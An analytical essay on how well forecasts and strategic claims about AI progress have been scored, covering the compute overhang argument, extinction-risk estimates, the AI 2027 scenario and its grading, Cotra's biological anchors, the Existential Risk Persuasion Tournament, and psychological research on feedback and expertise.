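If each observation favours one view by *k* to 1, reaching odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, requires *n* to be at least ln 20 / ln *k*. That is 17 observations at 1.2 to 1 and 5 at 2 to 1. If a dispute produces one usable observation a year, the weaker evidence takes 17 years rather than 5. For the extinction estimates, where the ratio is 1.03 to 1, it would take more than 100 separate worlds that each survived to 2100.

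Even 17 is optimistic, because some observations will favour the wrong view by chance. Suppose the correct view gives "yes" a 60% chance on each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and its rival gives it 50%. Each "yes" then favours the correct view by 1.2 to 1, but each "no" favours the rival by 1.25 to 1, so it takes about 150 questions on average to reach 20 to 1. If the two views give 80% and 40% instead, each "yes" favours the correct view by 2 to 1, and the average falls to about nine questions. One question on which the views sharply disagree is therefore far more informative than several on which they nearly agree.

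By this standard, Christiano had planned to treat a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as fairly strong evidence. He expected it to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, multiplying them by about 2.3. Four independent results of the same strength would have taken someone from even odds past 20 to 1. But there was only one such question, and the scores of OpenAI and Google hardly count as two observations, because the companies were developing similar systems at the same time.

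### The compute overhang

Researchers have used the compute overhang argument to justify making AI more capable, so it matters whether anyone can test it. A compute overhang is existing computing power that AI developers have not yet used. If they discover how to build powerful AI while the overhang is large, they can scale that AI up almost at once, and dangerous abilities may appear with little warning.

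According to Ngo, people had discussed overhangs since at least the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate of 2008, but only as a background consideration. Later they began to cite overhangs as a reason to hurry. The argument is that if developers make the easy improvements now, fewer will be left when AI becomes dangerous, so progress will be slower when slowness matters most.

OpenAI adopted this reasoning in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*) says that many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. They expected that reaching AGI early would make the takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

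The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives more of the steps in the argument. It argues that the overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later, because new chip technology or a rush of capital could suddenly increase the supply of computing power. A moratorium on large training runs would increase the overhang. The post also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

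Christiano extended the argument from computing power to other things that drive AI progress. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that publishing what AI systems can do reduces risk even if it attracts investment. He compared systems that are weak only for lack of investment to "dry tinder", and expected that more investment now would significantly slow progress later. He also preferred that the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a small budget leaves more room for a sudden increase.

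Ngo thinks the default assumption should be that earlier work lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up AI research gradually, and if so, early progress should compound. The overhang argument therefore works only if some other bottleneck holds progress back later. Ngo complains that people assumed there was one without saying what it was, while other safety-minded people were working to remove every candidate. Some promoted investment, some improved algorithms, and some made it easier for AI researchers to get US visas. He calls the unspecified bottleneck a "bottleneck of the gaps".

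Chips were the most plausible bottleneck, since factories take years to build. But Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, remembers its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang. Ngo also points out that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the supply of hardware has not stayed fixed while developers used up the spare capacity.

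Ngo still calls the argument unfalsifiable in one sense, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". A defender can say that a fast takeoff would have been faster without the early work, or credit that work if takeoff is slow.

Ngo's charge of incoherence is that people who accepted the overhang argument because they thought hardware would limit progress can't easily also believe in a software intelligence explosion that needs no more hardware. Many safety researchers, including Davidson and Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that such an explosion is imminent. Ngo doesn't expect one himself, but he says that if they are right, the work meant to reduce the overhang has been bringing it closer.

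A defender in the discussion replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim. Everyone agreed that faster work would bring dangerous AI sooner, but the claim was that progress would be slower *at a given level of ability*, because the world would have fewer chips when AI reached that level. This would hold even in a software explosion, since AI researchers with less computing power would improve their successors more slowly.

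The reply shows that a narrow version of the argument is coherent, but it doesn't show that the early work helped. Suppose progress at the dangerous level is proportional to the square root of available computing power. If AI reaches that level when the world has a quarter as much computing power, progress is half as fast, and a transition that would have taken one year takes two. But if early products like ChatGPT attract enough investment to quadruple the supply of chips, the benefit disappears and the danger still comes sooner. The defender conceded that this effect could undermine the argument and had not worked through the details.

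One commenter on Ngo's essay used to find the argument extremely convincing but now considers recent events reasonable evidence against it. They doubted that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster. Another accepted the narrow version in principle but thought the early work had been badly timed, because a software explosion now seemed likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware investment. These are judgments about a history that did not happen, so they can't settle the matter, but events can evidently make the argument more or less persuasive.

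Ngo asked for the best write-up of the argument so that he could respond to it. The defender knew of no great one but suggested Christiano's posts and *Superintelligence*. Ngo worried that different people would defend different versions at different times. The defender blamed the difficulty of the subject and the shortage of public analysis. Later events can hardly count against a claim that nobody has stated precisely. The defenders could make the claim more precise without waiting for takeoff, by estimating how much early products increased the supply of chips and how much that supply affects the pace of research.

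### Estimates of extinction risk

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar problem about probabilities of human extinction from AI. They think these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't object to people making them. They argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so, for example to companies that would lose money from a ban on openly released AI models. They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and think all three fail here.

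One way to estimate a risk is to look at past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

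A second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from physics how often larger ones occur. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number too close to zero to see on the graph.

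Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show whose judgment to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still require around a hundred million.

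These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question also concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough. A team with access to many insurance or engineering risks might be able to collect that many. The greater difficulty is that skill at predicting dam failures might not carry over to AI.

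Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out an event that then happens. They acknowledge reasons for bias in the other direction but leave these aside because people use the high estimates to argue for restrictions.

A reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a claim about an unprecedented future. They want governments to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection because a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and so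 has to treat it as large or small.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the view that probabilities express degrees of belief. On that view, people can assign a probability to an event that has never happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they argue that P(doom) estimates have too little evidence behind them to justify coercive laws.

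*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for unique events, including in policy. Hickman discloses working at Metaculus. According to the forum's summary, probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress, and they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects useful, and would take a forecaster's record on earlier milestones as evidence of how well they will predict later ones. They would not trust the same forecaster on extinction, because nobody has shown that skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction.

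## What happened when claims about the future of AI were scored?

People have mostly scored claims about how capable AI would become and how soon, and have seldom scored advice about what to do. Scoring has also changed minds less than one might hope. In the best-documented case, a scenario called *AI 2027*, the forecasters later moved their timeline by several years, mainly because they found faults in their own model and only partly because of what had happened in the meantime.

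### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this month-by-month story, AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, before the year ends. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the earlier scenario got almost everything right, but it put US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when both happened in 2022, and it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also wrote the text of *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

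The AI 2027 scenario is so detailed that it is bound to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his coauthors wanted it to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, because specific hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely. So when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, they scored how fast the world was moving along the path it described. A score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

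AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. It then applies that pace to the rest of the scenario. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and at 65% of the pace the same progress takes about 32 months. The takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

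| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how one combines the results. The paper averages within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories, which gives 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The paper prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and its authors were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it. This is a sensible reason, but forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by choosing the method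 when they make the forecast.

It was also unclear what the forecast had been. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a given success rate. The time horizon for coding at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve shown to the public, which contained an error.

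The forecasters found it hardest to grade *uplift*, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. After they published the scenario, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story, which left their estimate for the end of 2025 about the same as their original one for the start of that year. A reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had reviewed the grades, explains that the very low uplift score mostly reflected this correction rather than slow growth in uplift, so the grade combined a failed prediction with a mistaken estimate of how much AI was already helping.

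*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but readers were less sure about some of them. One asked how the post could grade the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The same reader had taken "frequently updated" AI models to mean models that retrain every day or week, whereas the post counted more frequent releases. The post called the story's description of companies training AI to follow a written set of principles an easy prediction, because it was already true when the story was published. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that nobody could grade the claims about alignment the way they could grade claims about benchmarks and revenue, at least until an AI system went badly wrong.

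Outsiders who tried to grade the scenario had similar trouble. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written six months after the scenario was published, needed corrections because its author had conflated two versions of a computer-use benchmark. The author then found a higher score that beat the scenario's projection for August, but developers didn't reach that score until October. In response to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a member of the scenario's team said that the team's median forecasts already ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033.

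In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's and uses 75% for further calculations. The rise from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the project changed what it graded. It dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where AI had fallen well short. It also replaced its single estimate of uplift with separate estimates for public AI systems and those companies use internally.

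Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They considered the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The next chapter, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, was less accurate, since the authors saw no sign of either.

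The grade had little effect on the forecast. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027. This calculation led Kokotajlo to move his own date forward by one month.

### A critic and a rebuilt model

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, at first planned to ignore *AI 2027* and "just wait for their predictions to fail". But the scenario kept spreading, so titotal read the code behind its timeline forecast and wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which is nearly as long as the write-up it criticises.

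The most striking fault was in a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% probability. They assumed that AI time horizons would first take 4.5 months to double, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve's time horizon becomes infinite within four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. titotal acknowledged that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found no good argument for using this one. Another three-parameter curve fitted the past data equally well and gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

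The forecast had other problems. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. titotal extended this assumption back in time and found it implied that research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of 3–30%. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal also found that the popular graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

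The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to fix several mistakes. They didn't accept that the faults undermined their conclusion that AI might well automate coding by 2027, and they challenged critics to build something better. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, but later crossed this out and said it plausibly would. Because the code was public, other people could check it without waiting for 2027. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, says that its author had tried the code earlier and set the probability of the strange curve to about zero, but had missed many of the other faults.

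Six months later the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two versions using Lifland's estimates. The forecast date for AI outperforming the best human coders moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments.

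The remaining year of the revision came from new parameter values, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than predicted. Outcome feedback can therefore directly account for about an eighth of the revision. Other new evidence may have influenced the rest, but the forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. They kept the idea that titotal had criticised most strongly, that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, because they expect AI eventually to outperform humans on tasks of any length.

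Other researchers soon used the new model in their own work, which is the kind of reuse that critics of macrostrategy say is missing. A researcher at METR found the model, with its 33 parameters, very complex and built a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports a median of late 2032 for almost complete automation of AI research. Both models extend current trends in computing power and algorithms, so their similar dates don't independently confirm each other.

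By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, rather than time horizon, because it is easier to say what level of uplift would mean that AI had automated coding. The simplest version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, putting automation in spring 2028.

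The result depends heavily on how helpful AI is now. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from a METR study as something like a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, the low figure moves the date to spring 2030 and the high one to autumn 2027. Better studies of today's programmers would reduce this uncertainty, so forecasters don't have to wait for superintelligence.

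The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. The forecasters admitted that they had not been clear whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They chose the second, which they considered more informative. This choice will make the forecasts harder to score, because they can attribute a missed date to any slowdown by governments or companies.

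### Biological anchors, six years later

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most influential AI timeline forecast of its time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. One estimate was based on the human brain, and another on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

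Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors report with what happened. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result with less computation. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year.

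Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander says it had to grow by about twelve factors of ten. If it grows *g*-fold every year, this takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years, which is about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. Starting from 2020, that moves the date from 2042 to 2032. The real models are more complicated but show a similar shift. Davidson's original median was in the early 2040s, and Crox got 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

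Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. In its data, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, since later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover.

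Cotra had written that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecast. A blogger called Nostalgebraist quoted this in a critique at the time and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". The remark was almost an aside. Nostalgebraist's main objection was that the forecast depended on computer chips continuing to improve, which turned out not to matter much. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, later argued, with two more years of data, that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that her model was overconfident because it treated uncertain quantities as fixed numbers. Critics had found the weak point early, but nobody could tell how large the error was without more data.

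Eliezer Yudkowsky did well in the retrospective for a reason he had not emphasised. He expected AI to arrive well before 2050 because researchers would find a new approach if the current one was too slow. Alexander thinks the date was about right, but the current approach turned out to be fast enough. Scoring only the date would give Yudkowsky credit without showing that his argument about new approaches was correct.

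In this retrospective, Alexander could compare Cotra's estimates of spending and efficiency with what companies did, but he could compare her median date only with what other forecasters now believe, since nobody can yet observe the true date. The AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison when it says that forecasts from computing power have "a surprisingly good track record". It cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted about 25 years ago that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their dates look good because other people's forecasts have moved towards them. The only prediction in the group whose date has passed is Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI in 2010, which was wrong.

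Researchers built on Cotra's report. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project kept the idea of effective compute but used trends in benchmark scores instead of comparisons with the brain. This looks much more like accumulation than one would expect from the general complaint about macrostrategy, and the claim they built on had separate, measurable parts.

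### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 to find out whether people who disagree about humanity's future can persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

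Debate did little to reduce the two sides' disagreement about extinction from AI, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. The organisers had also asked about events in the next few years, hoping to learn from the answers whose judgment to trust.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are language model tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

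| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his exchange with Yudkowsky. The four results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so they are better evidence of one shared mistake than of four. One therefore can't multiply the ratios between the columns and conclude that the results favoured the experts by about 65 to 1.

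Forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert expected 0.60 million.

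Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting on their own subjects were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who expects little to change could therefore score well overall and still miss what happened in AI. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend.

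The Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. People who had forecast the near future well were neither more nor less worried about extinction. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about using forecasting records to decide whom to believe on extinction. Near-term skill may still be relevant, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which would hide a weak relationship.

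More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. Leaving the decision to one person avoids a dispute over definitions and will make the question easy to score, but the result will be harder to interpret.

### Panels, crowds and annual scorecards

The Institute now also asks a standing panel the same questions repeatedly. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the panel's estimates of how large AI's impact will be by 2040, made in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The estimates use a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact the second time. The Institute has also said this year that recent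 benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts are correcting their forecasts too slowly to keep up with AI progress.

Forecasts on Metaculus also move as news comes in. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's grading of a 2024 essay that called general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", reports that Metaculus forecasts in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, the median on Metaculus's question about the first general AI system was October 2032. In December 2025, an aggregate of Metaculus and another site, Manifold, had given a 50% chance by 2030, but it combined questions with different definitions, so the three dates can't be read as a trend of forecasts moving later and then slightly earlier.

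According to the same scorecard, expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. But its table lists a median of 2040 for 2,778 AI researchers, so the size of the change depends on who counts as an expert. These shifts show that people changed their minds, but they don't score the forecasts. Only the arrival of general AI, or its failure to arrive, could show whether the forecasts moved in the right direction.

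Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose questions have resolved. Respondents expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual amount. The article argues that the lower-than-expected benchmark scores shouldn't much change the views of forecasters as a group.

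It also notes an obstacle to learning from such results. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But two people can agree on the scores and disagree on the date because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing human work, and even a perfect record of benchmark forecasts couldn't settle that disagreement.

The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page grades the report's own forecasts from a year earlier, each with a threshold and a deadline. Of ten forecasts from 2025, it counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The forecasters grade themselves, but they publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording. *2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts by individuals. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.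 It marks as false a 60% forecast that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

Errors have gone in both directions. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions its author had made in January. The author's estimate of AI time horizons had looked too cautious by early March. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

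### A strategy graded by someone who believed in it

These exercises all graded forecasts, whereas *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), by an AI safety researcher, grades a strategy. Its first part sets out "the plan" as the author understood it in 2024. Safety advocates would first buy time, mainly by persuading AI companies to commit to pausing if their systems became dangerous. Researchers would then make fairly powerful AI safe enough to do useful research, and finally use that research to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The author admits that people put the least effort into the last step, and that many hoped to improvise it.

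The plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development in the near future, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises. It also assumed that people lacked the time and ability to make superintelligence safe without help from AI. Finally, it assumed that researchers could get a lot of useful work out of relatively weak systems, and could describe the problems clearly enough for those systems to work on them.

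This led to advice to invest heavily in Anthropic, test AI systems for dangerous abilities, develop safety methods that work on current models, and prepare more ambitious research to hand over to AI later. According to the author, the community did most of this.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* lists what went wrong. The author helped write the original proposal for company commitments, and now thinks voluntary commitments probably won't hold. Other companies adopted weaker versions, and even Anthropic has since loosened its own. AI is progressing fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 is a real possibility, which hurts any plan that needs time. None of the most ambitious technical research has had a major success. Most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic, and the US government openly opposes "AI safety".

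This is valuable because people rarely go back to their own strategic advice and say which parts failed. The author even says that some of the failures show their own naivety. But it is much looser than grading *AI 2027*. The author reconstructed the plan two years later, so hindsight may have affected which assumptions they listed. The posts contain no probabilities or thresholds from 2024, and no standard for how much a research programme had to achieve to count as a success.

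Commenters also disagreed about what the author was grading. One said that the plan had belonged to people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately worked on alternatives. Another objected to the claim that the community no longer exists independently of Anthropic, since many safety organisations remain. A third thought the claim might be true of technical research but not of policy or public opinion.

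The verdict on Anthropic shows that the results are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. The plan recommended investing in the company, and people did. The author now sees the concentration of talent there as a reason for pessimism, because one company's mistakes or commercial motives could mislead most of the field, but sees Anthropic's better chance of gaining and keeping a lead as a reason for hope. Both could have resulted from the decision to invest, and the posts don't establish whether that decision helped on balance.

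The author answers no to the title's question. The reasons for hope include practical safety methods that have worked better than expected and a greater chance that governments outside the US will have influence. This reassessment may well be right, but readers have to trust most of the author's judgments about how much each reason counts.

### How far scoring has reached advice

These cases largely support the hypothesis that people have scored forecasts of capabilities and dates but seldom claims about what to do. Most of the graded forecasts concern benchmarks, revenue, computing power and time horizons. Some scorecards also include political events. *AI 2027* predicted what the Chinese government would do, and State of AI Report grades forecasts about foreign policy and opposition to data centres. These are still predictions about what governments and voters will do rather than advice.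 "Have we already lost?" is the one clear case here of grading advice, and it does so without agreed criteria. There may be others, since organisations can review their own strategies in private.

Scores for descriptive claims can still affect advice indirectly. A plan that needs ten years is a bad one if AI will transform the world in five, so a better forecast of the date can rule it out. This works only when people have said which advice depends on which forecast. The 2024 plan needed time, so faster progress counts against it, but the author doesn't say how much time would have been enough.

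Forecasting models may also make causal claims easier to score. The AI Futures Project says its August 2026 model can predict how much a policy that limits computing power would slow AI. A government would have to adopt such a policy before anyone could check the prediction, and even then no one could observe how fast AI would have progressed without it.

People also draw different practical lessons from similar failures. titotal concludes from the faults in *AI 2027* that people should avoid relying on predicted dates and choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Alexander concludes from Cotra's large error that people should want more forecasts, including flawed ones, and adjust their views a little in response to each. He adds that uncertainty is no reason to relax, since AI may arrive earlier or later than a failed forecast predicted. None of the scores shows which advice would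 lead to better decisions.

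## What does research on forecasting show about feedback?

Studies of forecasting suggest that people seldom develop good judgment without feedback, but that seeing outcomes improves their forecasts less than one might expect. In a four-year experiment on political forecasting, the clearest gains came from brief training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together. People who had already spent a year forecasting and seeing their scores did not do significantly better than newcomers. This is some evidence against the missing-feedback explanation, which implies that AI macrostrategy researchers would improve if they got feedback from events.

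### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expecting to disagree, and mostly agreed. They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

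Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these findings to teach new nurses, so that others could reuse what some nurses had learned from experience.

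Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they have such a skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman accepted this feedback, but he remained as confident as before in his judgment of each new candidate.

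People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before making his diagnosis. He was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate and links outcomes to the judgments that led to them, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

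In a kind environment, the setting where people learn matches the one where they apply what they learned, apart from random error. Hogarth and colleagues use the example of a manager who hires people based on a test. The first two columns of the table describe mismatches from their paper, and the third extends them to AI strategy.

| Mismatch | Hiring | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have worked | A funder never sees what rejected projects would have found |
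| The population has changed | Strong applicants have stopped applying | People apply lessons from weak AI systems to much stronger ones |
| The decision affects the outcome | People with high test scores get excellent mentors | A research group does well because funders chose it and then helped it |
| The cue is irrelevant | The manager judges applicants by their looks | Readers judge a strategist by skill at debate |

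A larger sample doesn't necessarily help with such mismatches. The manager could hire a thousand people and still learn nothing about those who failed the test. Similarly, a researcher could collect many more outcomes about current AI systems without learning how a far more capable system would behave. Macrostrategy specifically lacks feedback from cases that resemble the ones its advice is about.

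### Weather forecasters and doctors

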